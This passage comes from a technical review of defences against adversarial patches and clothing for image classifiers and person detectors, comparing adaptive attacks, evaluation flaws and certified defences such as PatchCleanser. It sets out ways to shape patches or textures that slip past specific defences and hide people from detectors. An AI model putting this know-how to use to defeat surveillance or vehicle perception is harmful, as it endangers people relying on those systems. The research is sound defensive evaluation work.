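Real clothes also sit slightly differently on each body. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues made the texture 10 per cent larger than needed and used a randomly shifted crop of it at each step. They then printed the central crop.

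The formula sums over three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN: one without a defence, one with FNC, and one that its developers had adversarially trained on faint noise. Zhang and colleagues call the result the ensemble texture. They also made textures using each version alone.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

For the physical test, two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack counted as successful on a video frame if the detector returned no box that had more than 50 per cent confidence and overlapped enough with the person. The table compares the rendered and the real clothes, with all figures in per cent. A low AP and a high success rate are good for the attacker.

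| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Rendered: AP, texture made on undefended detector | Rendered: AP, ensemble texture | Real clothes: success, texture made on undefended detector | Real clothes: success, ensemble texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.19 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 62.65 | 11.08 | 5.47 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 7.59 | 3.71 | 95.31 | 98.44 |
| Gradient smoothing | 0.87 | 1.19 | 28.12 | 82.81 |
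| IDBD (filters by entropy and contrast) | 1.72 | 0.76 | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 0.43 | 0.60 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| APE (clips unusual features in suspect areas) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| UDF (adds a trained frame around the image) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 72.66 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 5.32 | 17.24 | 78.91 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 0.02 | 0.60 | 96.09 | 96.09 |

The ensemble clothes fooled the undefended detector in 96.09 per cent of frames and every defended detector in at least 64.84 per cent. The abstract gives the first figure as 96.06, which is probably a misprint. All the physical rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 frames in all, and 96.06 per cent of 128 is not a whole number. So few frames, showing only two people, leave room for error, but hardly enough to make any of the nine defences look effective.

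Only adversarial training and FNC were tested against an adaptive attack. For the rendered clothes, Zhang and colleagues optimised a separate texture against each, which reduced AP to 5.97 and 0.91 respectively. Both defences were also part of the ensemble. The other seven defences, including gradient smoothing, were tested only against textures made without them, and an attack aimed at them might have been even more effective.

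Gradient smoothing gave almost no protection in the rendered test, where the detector's AP was 0.87. Under the same defence, AP was 89.21 for people in clothes with a random pattern, so a busy pattern alone does not hide the wearer. In the physical test, gradient smoothing cut the success rate of clothes designed against the undefended detector from 96.09 to 28.12 per cent. Printing and filming seem to have weakened the texture enough for the defence to work. The ensemble clothes still had a success rate of 82.81 per cent against the defence.

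Gradient smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 67.97 to 78.91 per cent of frames when the clothes were designed using only the adversarially trained detector. Such a detector may be harder to fool with fine detail. If so, a texture that fools it would need broader shapes, which would leave less for gradient smoothing to detect. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same success rates as no defence for all four sets of clothes in the study. Both rely on networks trained to recognise patches, which probably found nothing to remove. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports a similar result in a driving simulator, where trained patch finders removed noisy patches but missed a camouflage pattern, and gradient smoothing was too weak to remove the noise.

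### Whether the comparison is fair

A defender could reply that these methods were built for small patches and should not be judged on patterns that cover the whole body. This is correct about the original papers' claims, since neither Hayes nor Naseer and colleagues said that their defences would stop adversarial clothing.

But gradient smoothing also fails on small patches when the attacker adapts. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked several defences on Faster R-CNN with full knowledge of each. The table gives AP in per cent. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing patterns, tested on rendered people.

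| Defence | Small patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient smoothing | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The detector did worse against the small patch with gradient smoothing than without it. According to the appendix of *PBCAT*, the smoothing defence was reimplemented from its published description, so its settings may not have been ideal. Still, the result agrees with what Chiang and colleagues found for classifiers.

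PBCAT, the method Li and colleagues propose, also weakens the reply that it is unreasonable to expect a defence to cope with more than the attack it was designed for. It trains the detector on small patches combined with faint noise over the whole image, and never on clothing, yet the detector kept most of its accuracy against both clothing patterns. The faint noise was essential. Training on small patches alone left AP at 1.6 and 0.8 against the two clothing patterns and did not help against the small patch either.

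A real attacker also chooses how much to cover, and has good reason to cover more even without a defence, because a small patch on the chest is useless when the camera is behind the wearer. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, rendered people from many angles and tested attacks on an undefended YOLOv5. A single AdvPatch on the clothing hid the person in 12.6 per cent of images, about the same as a random camouflage pattern (12.8 per cent). Repeating the patch over all the clothing raised this to 62.1 per cent.

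Attackers on the road can also use images larger than a small sticker. In simulations reported in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vehicle with a large screen on its back led a self-driving car away from its route. The attack worked on 13 of 14 routes when the car had no defence, and on 9 when it used a form of gradient smoothing that blurs sharp areas instead of darkening them. On four of the five routes where the attack failed against this defence, the car had followed the attacker for 98 to 99 per cent of the way. The images on the screen were not adapted to the defence.

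Adversarial clothing works less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern, and its success against gradient smoothing dropped markedly beyond about 6 metres. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) points out that earlier designs target single frames and do not keep a moving wearer hidden. A success rate of 82.81 per cent means the detector still finds the person in about one frame in six, which may be enough where a single detection raises an alarm.

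The reply is strongest where something other than the defender's preference limits the patch, such as a sticker on a road sign that drivers must still be able to read. There, the whole-body results are weak evidence about either 2018 defence, and the relevant evidence is the adaptive attacks with small patches, which had already defeated both defences.

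## How later detect-and-remove defences were tested

Later designers mostly kept the 2018 approach of finding and removing patches, but used different signs to detect them. The best argument for this, which Zheng and colleagues made for Jedi and Zmask, is that an attacker who hides a property the patch needs also weakens the attack. A patch may well need such a property, because it covers only a small area but has to outweigh everything else in the picture.

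An inequality makes the argument easier to test. Let E be the greatest effect that any patch can have on the model, and E(s) the greatest effect when the sign stays below the level s at which the defence reacts. Hiding the patch then costs the attacker E − E(s). Nobody can compute E(s), so researchers search for hidden patches and measure the effect F of the best one they find. Since F is at most E(s),

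E − F ≥ E − E(s)

If E is known, a test can overstate how much hiding weakens an attack, but it can't understate it. A weak search makes hiding any sign appear to weaken the attack, even when a better attacker could suppress that sign without losing anything. Five defences published between 2023 and 2026 came with adaptive tests, and the quality of their searches varied greatly.

### High entropy

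Jedi looks for areas with unpredictable pixel values. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, measure this by the entropy of a small window,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with brightness k. A blank wall has an entropy of 0 bits, a window with four equally common brightness levels has 2 bits, and the maximum for 256 levels is 8.

Entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. A row with brightness values 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 has the same entropy as one with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, although the second is much smoother. A patch smooth enough to escape gradient smoothing may therefore have enough entropy for Jedi to find it.

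Tarchoun and colleagues found that the mean entropy of patches was about 30 per cent higher than that of natural images. They also ran Brown and colleagues' attack from a plain starting image, and the entropy rose past the natural average to near the maximum. They conclude that patches tend towards higher entropy as they become more effective. But the attack did nothing to discourage high entropy, just as LaVAN did nothing to discourage sharp contrast, so the experiment shows that patches usually have high entropy but not that they must have it to work.

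Jedi maps the entropy of the image, applies a threshold that depends on the image, and discards scattered areas. A small trained network then completes the shape of the patch, and inpainting fills it. Jedi restored up to 94 per cent of the outputs that patches had spoilt, compared with 75 per cent for gradient smoothing. It located 87 to 93 per cent of conventional patches but only 38.80 per cent of natural-looking ones, while gradient smoothing located 73.11 per cent of the natural-looking ones.

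For their adaptive test, Tarchoun and colleagues limited the patch's entropy while optimising it. The resulting patches escaped detection but lost much of their effect, as expected if evading detection requires a weaker patch.

Other researchers attacked Jedi differently and got mixed results. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used BPDA on images that the classifier Inception v3 had labelled correctly. With Jedi, accuracy was 67.6 per cent under Adversarial Patch but 20.3 per cent under LaVAN, not far above the 8.2 per cent without a defence. Zhang and colleagues' paper on spectral decomposition tested Jedi on the object detector Faster R-CNN. When the attacker used the identity function as a stand-in for Jedi, average precision (AP) was 64.40 per cent, compared with 36.99 per cent without a defence.

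Jedi protected against some informed attacks, but the LaVAN result is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-entropy patches are weak. Either the patches had low enough entropy to escape detection without losing much of their effect, or they kept their high entropy and Jedi failed to remove them properly. Tarchoun and colleagues attribute high entropy partly to the need for one patch to work on many images, which doesn't apply when an attacker fits a patch to a single image.

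### Errors in restoration

*DiffPAD* looks for a different sign of the patch but kept the adaptive test that Naseer and colleagues had used in 2018. The defence shrinks the image and restores its resolution with a diffusion model. This usually changes the patch more than the rest of the picture, so the defence estimates the patch's area by counting the pixels that changed most. It then slides a square of that area over the image, picks the position that contains the largest number of these pixels, and repaints the square with the same diffusion model.

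*DiffPAD* includes a proof that the total change cannot exceed a bound that grows with the area of the patch. This helps to justify estimating the patch's size from the change. It does not guarantee that the defence will find the patch, because an attacker wants the change to be small and only a lower bound would prevent that.

The defence worked very well against attackers who ignored it. Without a defence, the Adversarial Patch attack cut the accuracy of the ConvNeXt classifier to 4.7 per cent. With the defence, the classifier was 82.3 per cent accurate under the attack, the same as on clean images.

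The adaptive test again used BPDA with the identity function as the approximation of the defence. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that this is common because computing exact gradients through a diffusion model takes a lot of time and memory. Accuracy on Inception v3 fell from 94.1 per cent on clean images to 90.0 per cent under Adversarial Patch and 88.3 per cent under LaVAN.

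These are the best results in the paper's comparison, but the attacker's search was limited to 100 steps, whereas the paper's ordinary versions of the same attacks had 500. The identity also gives the attacker no direction for reducing the restoration error, so a patch could escape only by chance. An attacker could instead penalise the difference between the patch and a copy shrunk and enlarged again by ordinary interpolation, but the test did not include such a penalty. It is differentiable, takes little computation, and would favour smooth patches, as the penalty used against gradient smoothing did.

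The comparison is also uneven. *DiffPAD* takes the figures for rival defences from Kang and colleagues, who had attacked their own diffusion-based defence more thoroughly, using a stand-in for its thresholds and averaging over its random choices. Their defence kept 88.3 per cent accuracy under Adversarial Patch and 71.9 per cent under LaVAN. The gap of 16.4 points under LaVAN may reflect a better defence, a weaker attack or both.

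### Many thresholds at once

Both Jedi and the watermarking defence compare a map of the image with a single threshold. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue that this makes a defence brittle, because an attacker can adjust a patch until the image resembles a clean one at that threshold. Their detector, also called SpaNN, uses 20 thresholds. It flags attacks but does not repair the image.

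SpaNN takes the output of an early layer of the protected network and marks every unit whose activity exceeds a threshold. It does this for 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95 per cent of the maximum activity in steps of 5. At each threshold, it groups neighbouring marked units into clusters and records the number of marked units, the number of clusters, the average distance between units within a cluster and how much that distance varies. A small network turns these 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

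In a test with photographs of people, SpaNN distinguished clean images from successfully attacked ones with 90.15 per cent accuracy. A detector based on Jedi reached 68.94 per cent. One based on Themis, which uses fixed thresholds to find dense activity in the same early layer as SpaNN, reached 87.88 per cent.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues then gave the attacker the loss

(1 − γ) · (ordinary attack loss) + γ · (SpaNN's score)

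and trained five patches for each of seven values of γ, from 0 to 0.95. A higher γ gives more weight to escaping detection. They measured how often each patch hid people from the undefended detector and how often SpaNN noticed it. Patches that evaded SpaNN were less effective, and once the attack began to compromise detection, its effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The paper gives these results as curves, without the numbers.

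This is direct evidence of a trade-off, but its strength depends on how the attack computed the slope of SpaNN's score. All 80 numbers come from maps in which each unit is either marked or not, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere, as it is with rounding. Byrd Victorica and colleagues do not name a stand-in for the marking or the clustering that the attack used to compute the slope.

Without a stand-in, the second term would give the attack no gradient to follow, and raising γ to 0.95 would only shrink the gradient of the ordinary loss to a twentieth. With some optimisers, that alone would leave the patch unfinished, making it both weaker and less conspicuous, so the curves could show a trade-off that does not exist.

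### Patches that also evaded other detectors

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested the same patches on other detectors without optimising them again. The patches reduced detection by the Jedi-based and Themis-based detectors much more than adaptive attacks had in the original papers on those defences. NAPGuard, the patch finder trained on examples, was unaffected at most values of γ, but at 0.95 its detection rate fell sharply, and noticeably more than SpaNN's.

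If an attack aimed at one defence damages a second defence more than the second defence's own adaptive test did, that test was probably too weak. It would also mean that the signs the two defences look for overlap, so an attacker who suppresses one sign suppresses others too. Adding a new sign to an old one would then protect less than a designer might expect.

However, part of the drop may have occurred simply because some patches did not affect the model's output. The Jedi-based and Themis-based detectors raise an alarm only if covering a suspicious area changes that output, so they raise no alarm when they cover a patch that has no effect. In the ordinary tests on photographs of people, the Jedi-based detector's accuracy was 68.94 per cent for patches that worked and 50.90 per cent, about the level of guessing, for patches that did not. The Themis-based detector's accuracy fell less, from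 87.88 to 81.76 per cent.

The patches optimised against SpaNN were less effective, so the other detectors would have missed more of them even if none had become better hidden. Byrd Victorica and colleagues make this point about ObjectSeeker, a defence that covers parts of the image regardless of what the patch looks like, but not about Jedi or Themis. Counting only the patches that still hid a person would separate the effect of weaker patches from the effect of better-hidden ones.

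### Several anomalies at once

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines several signs of a patch in a defence called APEX. It first runs the object detector with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.1 and crops every area that might contain a person, so that a tiny patch is not lost in a large scene. It then blurs each crop and maps where neighbouring windows have low mutual information, a sign PAD also uses. Windows with high entropy get extra weight. A second map marks abrupt changes in the direction and size of the image gradient. APEX merges the two maps, uses the segmentation model SAM to outline the suspect region, and repaints it.

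APEX had its largest lead over earlier methods on patches that those methods tended to miss. On the detector YOLOv3, it raised AP against AdvPatch from 38.51 to 90.23 per cent, two points above PAD. Against a natural-looking patch called LAP, it raised AP from 15.67 to 76.84 per cent, while PAD raised it to 60.23.

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence and designed three adaptive losses. The first adds a penalty for the number of boxes above a confidence threshold, to stop APEX from cutting out the right area. The second makes the patch's average colour and spread of values match those of a ring around it. The third combines the two. With the defence in place, AP was slightly lower under the adaptive attacks than under the ordinary attack. They concluded that an attacker can weaken the anomalies but not remove them.

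None of the three losses is computed through the maps, SAM or the repainting. They are rough substitutes for what the defence measures. The count of boxes, for example, also has zero gradient almost everywhere.

Matching averages and spreads does not control mutual information either. Suppose a window of the patch has the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. An identical neighbouring window has one bit of mutual information with it. If the neighbour instead has the values 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, its average and spread are unchanged, but the mutual information is zero, because a value in one window no longer helps to predict the value at the same place in the other. Both cases satisfy the penalty, but APEX would treat only the second as suspicious.

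Wang and colleagues also describe an attack on the map of abrupt changes, but their formulas include no term for it except the smoothness penalty that AdvPatch already uses. A better attacker could replace the counting step in the mutual information calculation with a smooth approximation and optimise the patch against the map directly. Until someone tries this, the small loss of AP is weak evidence of how hard the anomalies are to hide.

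### Spectral decomposition with adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative adaptive tests of the five. Their adversarial spectrum defence (ASD) uses wavelets to split a greyscale copy of the image into fine, medium and coarse detail, then blurs areas where the detail is strong at any level. The detector runs on four versions of the image, each processed to a different depth, and ASD merges the resulting boxes. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining ASD with a detector adversarially trained on faint noise.

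ASD is meant to remove strong patterns, and the trained detector is meant to withstand weak ones. An attacker who weakens a patch's pattern to get it past ASD then has to defeat the detector.

They attacked the defence in three ways. The first, a direct attack, follows gradients through the detector and the blurring. The second adds a penalty on the strength of the wavelet detail. The third keeps all the patch's pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585, a range equal to ASD's threshold of 0.17 at the finest level. The table gives AP for people on Faster R-CNN, with patches made by AdvPatch.

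| Attack | ASD, ordinary detector | ASD, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| Penalty on wavelet detail | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| Limited range of pixel values | 58.78% | 92.71% |

The third attack needs no gradient through the defence, because it guarantees that ASD will not react to the inside of the patch. Zhang and colleagues prove that if pixel values stay within ε of a constant, the wavelet detail at level i is at most 2ⁱε. With ε = 0.085, the detail is at most 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68 at the three levels, which are exactly ASD's thresholds.

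The ranking of ASD and Jedi depended on how ASD was attacked. Jedi kept AP at 64.40. ASD on the ordinary detector scored about 7 points higher than Jedi under the direct attack, but nearly 6 points lower under the limited-range attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked Jedi in only one way, so a better attack might lower its AP too.

Zhang and colleagues' case for combining ASD with adversarial training has a gap, because large changes to pixels can produce weak wavelet detail. They state that weak detail necessarily means small changes, so that adversarial training covers whatever ASD misses, but they prove only that small changes produce weak detail.

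A patch that brightens steadily from left to right by 0.04 per pixel produces wavelet detail of 0.04 at the first level, 0.16 at the second and 0.64 at the third, all below the thresholds. Yet it goes from black to white in 25 pixels, whereas the adversarial training covered changes of only about 0.03. An attacker could also stay below the thresholds by using colour, because a red and a green that become the same grey produce no wavelet detail.

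It is unclear whether such patterns can hide a person from the trained detector. The attack that penalised wavelet detail could in principle have found them. It was the strongest of the three attacks against the combined defence, but it still left AP at 88.00. Zhang and colleagues used only one weight for the penalty, and other weights might have produced a more damaging patch.

### How much hiding costs

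The limited-range attack gives the clearest estimate of how much effect a patch loses by evading the defence, because it restricts the patch in the same way for both detectors. On the ordinary detector with no defence, an unrestricted patch lowered AP from 96.21 to 36.99, a loss of 59 points. When ASD was added to the same detector, the restricted patch lowered AP from 96.34 to 58.78, a loss of 38 points. The restricted patch therefore evaded the defence and kept about 63 per cent of the unrestricted patch's effect.

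On the adversarially trained detector, the corresponding losses were about 40 points for the unrestricted patch and 3 for the restricted one, so hiding reduced the effect by more than 90 per cent. The sign and the limit were the same in both cases. How much hiding weakened the patch therefore depended mostly on whether the model already resisted weak patterns, which is not guaranteed when a defence is only placed in front of an existing model.

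Combining ASD with adversarial training also helped against adversarial patterns on clothing that covers the whole body. Under adaptive attack with the AdvTexture pattern, AP was 15.86 with ASD alone, 29.08 with adversarial training alone and 70.08 with both. With AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern that uses only four colours and has weaker contrasts, the figures were 4.71, 39.59 and 54.64. Adding ASD to adversarial training raised AP less against AdvCaT, as expected, because ASD removes strong patterns.

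Several results from earlier tests count against the argument in its general form. The patches that Subramanya and colleagues hid from the Grad-CAM map still worked on more than three in four images. Chiang and colleagues defeated gradient smoothing with small patches that lost almost none of their effect. Nearly all of Dutta and Zhang's invisible patches got past DiffPAD, so they apparently did not depend much on a large restoration error.

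*Jujutsu* (2021), which proposes a defence that repaints areas found with a saliency map, reports tests against two attackers who knew about the defence. One tried to manipulate the map. The other accepted that the defence would find the patch and trained the patch to keep working with 50 or 75 per cent of its area masked. This second attacker targets the removal step and does not hide the sign that reveals the patch, so any drawback of hiding it does not apply.

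DiffPAD has a similar weakness, because it assumes a single patch that fits inside a square. *DiffPAD* acknowledges that irregular shapes, such as patterned spectacle frames, may break this assumption. An attacker could also place two patches far apart, and the defence would repaint only one square, even if each patch were as easy to detect as a single one.

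## What certified defences guarantee instead

Testing a defence with adaptive attacks gives the lowest accuracy that anyone has forced it to so far. Chiang and colleagues published a defence alongside their 2020 attacks and proved a minimum accuracy for it that no later attack can lower.

### Upper and lower bounds

Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. If a model labels 40 of 100 images correctly under one attack, and a proof guarantees correct labels for 25 of the 100 under any attack the certificate considers, its worst-case accuracy against those attacks is between 25 and 40 per cent.

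Chiang and colleagues certified 24.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for their own defence against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and the IFGSM attack left accuracy at 29.1 per cent. Apart from sampling error, the defence's worst-case accuracy therefore lies between those two figures. For the watermarking defence, the adaptive attack on the same kind of images gives an upper bound of 15.6 per cent, and nobody has proved a lower bound above zero.

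### Interval bound propagation

The proof uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which other researchers had developed to defend against faint noise. The defender fixes a location for the patch. Each pixel inside the patch may take any value in the interval [0, 1], while each pixel outside keeps its known value. The defender then calculates the range of values every neuron could take, layer by layer.

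Take a neuron with three inputs, a pixel outside the patch with a brightness of 0.6 and two pixels inside the patch. The weights are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8, and the bias is 0.1. The output is highest when the attacker sets the second pixel to 1 and the third to 0:

0.6 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.2

It is lowest when the attacker does the opposite:

0.6 + 0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.1

The neuron's interval is therefore [−0.1, 1.2], and a ReLU turns it into [0, 1.2]. For a whole layer with weights W and bias b, the same calculation is

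upper = W·c + |W|·r + b and lower = W·c − |W|·r + b

where c holds the midpoints of the input intervals and r their half-widths. In the example this gives 0.55 ± 0.65.

At the last layer, every label has an interval of possible scores. No patch at this location can change the answer if the correct label's lowest possible score is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label. For example, this holds if the correct label is "dog", "dog" must score at least 2.1, and no other label can score above 1.8. The defender repeats the check for every location, or 28 × 28 = 784 times for a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image. The image gets a certificate only if it passes at every location.

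An image can fail the check even though no harmful patch exists, because the method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the value of the same patch pixel, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its intervals narrow, using a loss based on the worst-case gaps between the correct label and the others.

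### The price on CIFAR-10

Networks trained this way had 33.9 per cent clean accuracy and 24.9 per cent certified accuracy against the 5 by 5 patch. Ordinary networks in the same comparison had 66.5 per cent clean accuracy. A larger model reached 47.8 per cent clean accuracy and 30.3 per cent certified accuracy, though its architecture can reach about 89 per cent clean accuracy.

Checking every patch location at each training step would have taken almost 15 days for the larger model, so Chiang and colleagues trained it on a few locations at a time. They still checked every location when certifying images. They did not expect the current method to scale to ImageNet. A 32 by 32 pixel patch can occupy 37,249 locations on a 224 by 224 image, and each would need its own pass through a far larger network.

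If attacks are rare, the loss of accuracy on clean images outweighs the protection, as it did with the 2018 defences. The smaller certified networks are guaranteed to make fewer mistakes than ordinary ones only when more than about 57 per cent of images contain a patch.

### How a heuristic can score higher without being safer

In this test, the watermarking defence scored 59.3 per cent against attackers who ignored it, about twice what the certified networks scored under IFGSM. The adaptive attack reduced the watermarking defence's score to 15.6 per cent, whereas no attack within the threat model can bring the certified networks below 24.9 per cent on the images tested.

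In every setting where Chiang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on one of the 2018 defences, the defence's accuracy fell below IBP's certified accuracy. On MNIST with a 2 by 2 patch, IBP's certified accuracy was 91.6 per cent, slightly higher than gradient smoothing's accuracy even against the ordinary attack.

An uncertified defence may still be as safe as a certified one. It might withstand every patch on half the images without anyone being able to prove it. Chiang and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison, partly because it offers no guarantee and partly because it takes a lot of computation, so their results do not compare it with IBP.

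### Masking on ImageNet

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) later made certificates practical for large classifiers by masking parts of the image. It slides a mask over the image in steps small enough that at least one position covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. If the classifier gives the same label under all 36, the defence returns that label. If not, it takes each mask that led to a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. If all the second predictions for a mask match its minority label, the defence returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

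The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks coincide. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one first mask hides it completely, so the classifier gives the correct label there and the first round cannot be unanimously wrong. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. A correct minority label does pass, because a first mask that hides the patch gives the correct label under every second mask. The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pixels, so the defender can certify an image without trying any attacks.

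On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1 per cent of images against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, compared with 26.0 per cent for the best earlier certified defence. Its clean accuracy was 83.9 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the undefended classifier. The main drawback is computing time. According to *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

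The table compares reported ImageNet results for one square patch of about 2 per cent, anywhere in the image.

| Defence | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 62.1% | 83.9% |
| PatchCleanser with improved classifier training (2023) | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| CertMask (2025) | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| PatchCURE, as measured in 2026 | 53.4% | 81.4% |
| MRCert (2026) | 39.5% | 81.3% |

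The improved training comes from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). The last two rows come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which also tested a smaller patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5 per cent of the image. Against that patch, PatchCURE certified 63.5 per cent of images, with a clean accuracy of 81.6 per cent.

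The proof behind the highest figure, 75.5 per cent, has a gap. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any patch completely. If the predictions disagree and some label has exactly six votes, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the vote then picks the correct label.

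It need not do so. Suppose a seventh mask hides most of the patch, and the classifier also recovers the correct label under that mask. The correct label now has seven votes, so the rule for six no longer applies, and the attacker's label can win as the majority. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal added their second round because an attacker can manipulate the predictions in which the patch is still visible. The highest figure in the table with a complete proof is therefore 64.9 per cent.

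Some defences achieve higher figures with a weaker guarantee. Certified detection guarantees an alarm when a patch changes the label, but it does not guarantee that the system will recover the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 70.1 and 73.6 per cent on ImageNet for two classifiers, again with a 32 by 32 patch. An attacker can still make such a system unusable by setting off the alarm every time.

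### A valid certificate that covers almost nothing

A certified defence is of little use if few images meet the conditions of its proof. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 96.1 per cent, but certified accuracy was only 4.8 per cent. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. An image is not certified if the model misclassifies even one of its 666 masked versions.

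The same classifier was 74.6 per cent accurate under patches optimised without the defence, slightly less than with no defence (76.6 per cent). Its worst-case accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 4.8 and 74.6 per cent. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on signs partly hidden by the defence's own masks. This raised certified accuracy to 60.0 per cent and lowered clean accuracy to 93.7 per cent, without changing the defence or its proof.

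### Patches outside the assumptions

Every certificate depends on the defender's assumptions about the size, shape and number of patches. The masks described above cover any patch up to 32 pixels wide, but one 33 pixels wide can sit where no single mask covers it. The classifier may still give the correct label, but the proof no longer applies. A defender can allow for larger patches by using larger masks, but these hide more of the scene. When PatchCleanser allowed for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, its certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 20.5 per cent.

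Allowing for other shapes or more patches also lowers certified accuracy. In tests on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2 per cent against a square covering 1 per cent of the picture, but only 49.8 per cent against any rectangle of that area. They certified 63.2 per cent against one 2 per cent square and 45.8 per cent against two 1 per cent squares. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. IBP was less affected by changes of shape. The larger CIFAR-10 model, trained only on squares, had certified accuracy of 25.1 to 30.7 per cent for rectangles, lines and other shapes of roughly the same area.

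Certified accuracy is also a statistic about test images whose correct labels are known, so an operator cannot use it to judge whether a particular camera image is safe. Running PatchCleanser's check on incoming pictures, only to see whether all masked versions agree with the unmasked one, does not solve this problem. If someone attacks a certifiable image with an allowed patch and changes its predicted label, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. The masked and unmasked versions then disagree, so the check fails on the attacked images, where the operator most needs it.

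Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to solve this problem by using up to four masks. For 15.6 per cent of ImageNet images, it guarantees that both the clean image and every version with an added 32 by 32 patch receive the correct label and a certificate.

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) violates the assumption that the patch is confined to one place. The attack divides the image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and alters a selection of them spread across the picture. During optimisation it repeatedly blacks out random areas, so that it keeps working when a mask hides some of the altered squares. Without this step, the classifier protected by PatchCleanser remained 86.7 per cent accurate, even though the altered squares were still scattered.

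On ImageNet images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, DorPatch reduced accuracy with PatchCleanser to 10.2 per cent by altering 3 per cent of the pixels. LaVAN patches with the same number of pixels left accuracy at 89.1 per cent. DorPatch splits its patch into pieces that no single mask can cover together, so it lies outside the set of attacks that PatchCleanser certifies. It therefore does not contradict the proof, but it shows that the proof leaves out a feasible attack. In a physical test by He and colleagues, the pieces were printed, stuck on pictures of street signs and photographed. With 12 per cent of the pixels altered, accuracy with PatchCleanser was at most 2.4 per cent.

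In the digital test, 49.8 per cent of the attacked images received a wrong label that also passed PatchCleanser's agreement check. He and colleagues call these wrong labels certified, but they have no valid certificate, because the theorem requires a clean image with a known label. Xiang and colleagues expressly do not guarantee individual images in the wild. An operator might wrongly treat a passed check as proof that the label is correct.

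DorPatch also got past the 2018 defences without being optimised against them. Under DorPatch, accuracy was 35.9 per cent with gradient smoothing and 19.6 per cent with the watermarking defence, compared with 99.8 and 98.7 per cent under LaVAN.

PatchCleanser can apply several masks at once to cover separate pieces of a patch, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. He et al. calculate that two rounds with two masks at a time take about 198,000 runs of the classifier per image, and 25.5 million with three. They could test only a single round with two masks, which raised accuracy against DorPatch from 10.2 to 16.3 per cent.

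## How to test a defence that has no proof

Certified defences give guarantees only for patches that meet their assumptions, and they usually reduce accuracy or take more computing time. Many developers will therefore keep using defences supported only by experiments, which are only as reliable as the attacks they use. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for these tests, based on errors that had invalidated earlier ones. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. The checklist, combined with advice from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, gives a procedure that would probably have exposed the main weaknesses of the 2018 tests.

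### Before the first attack

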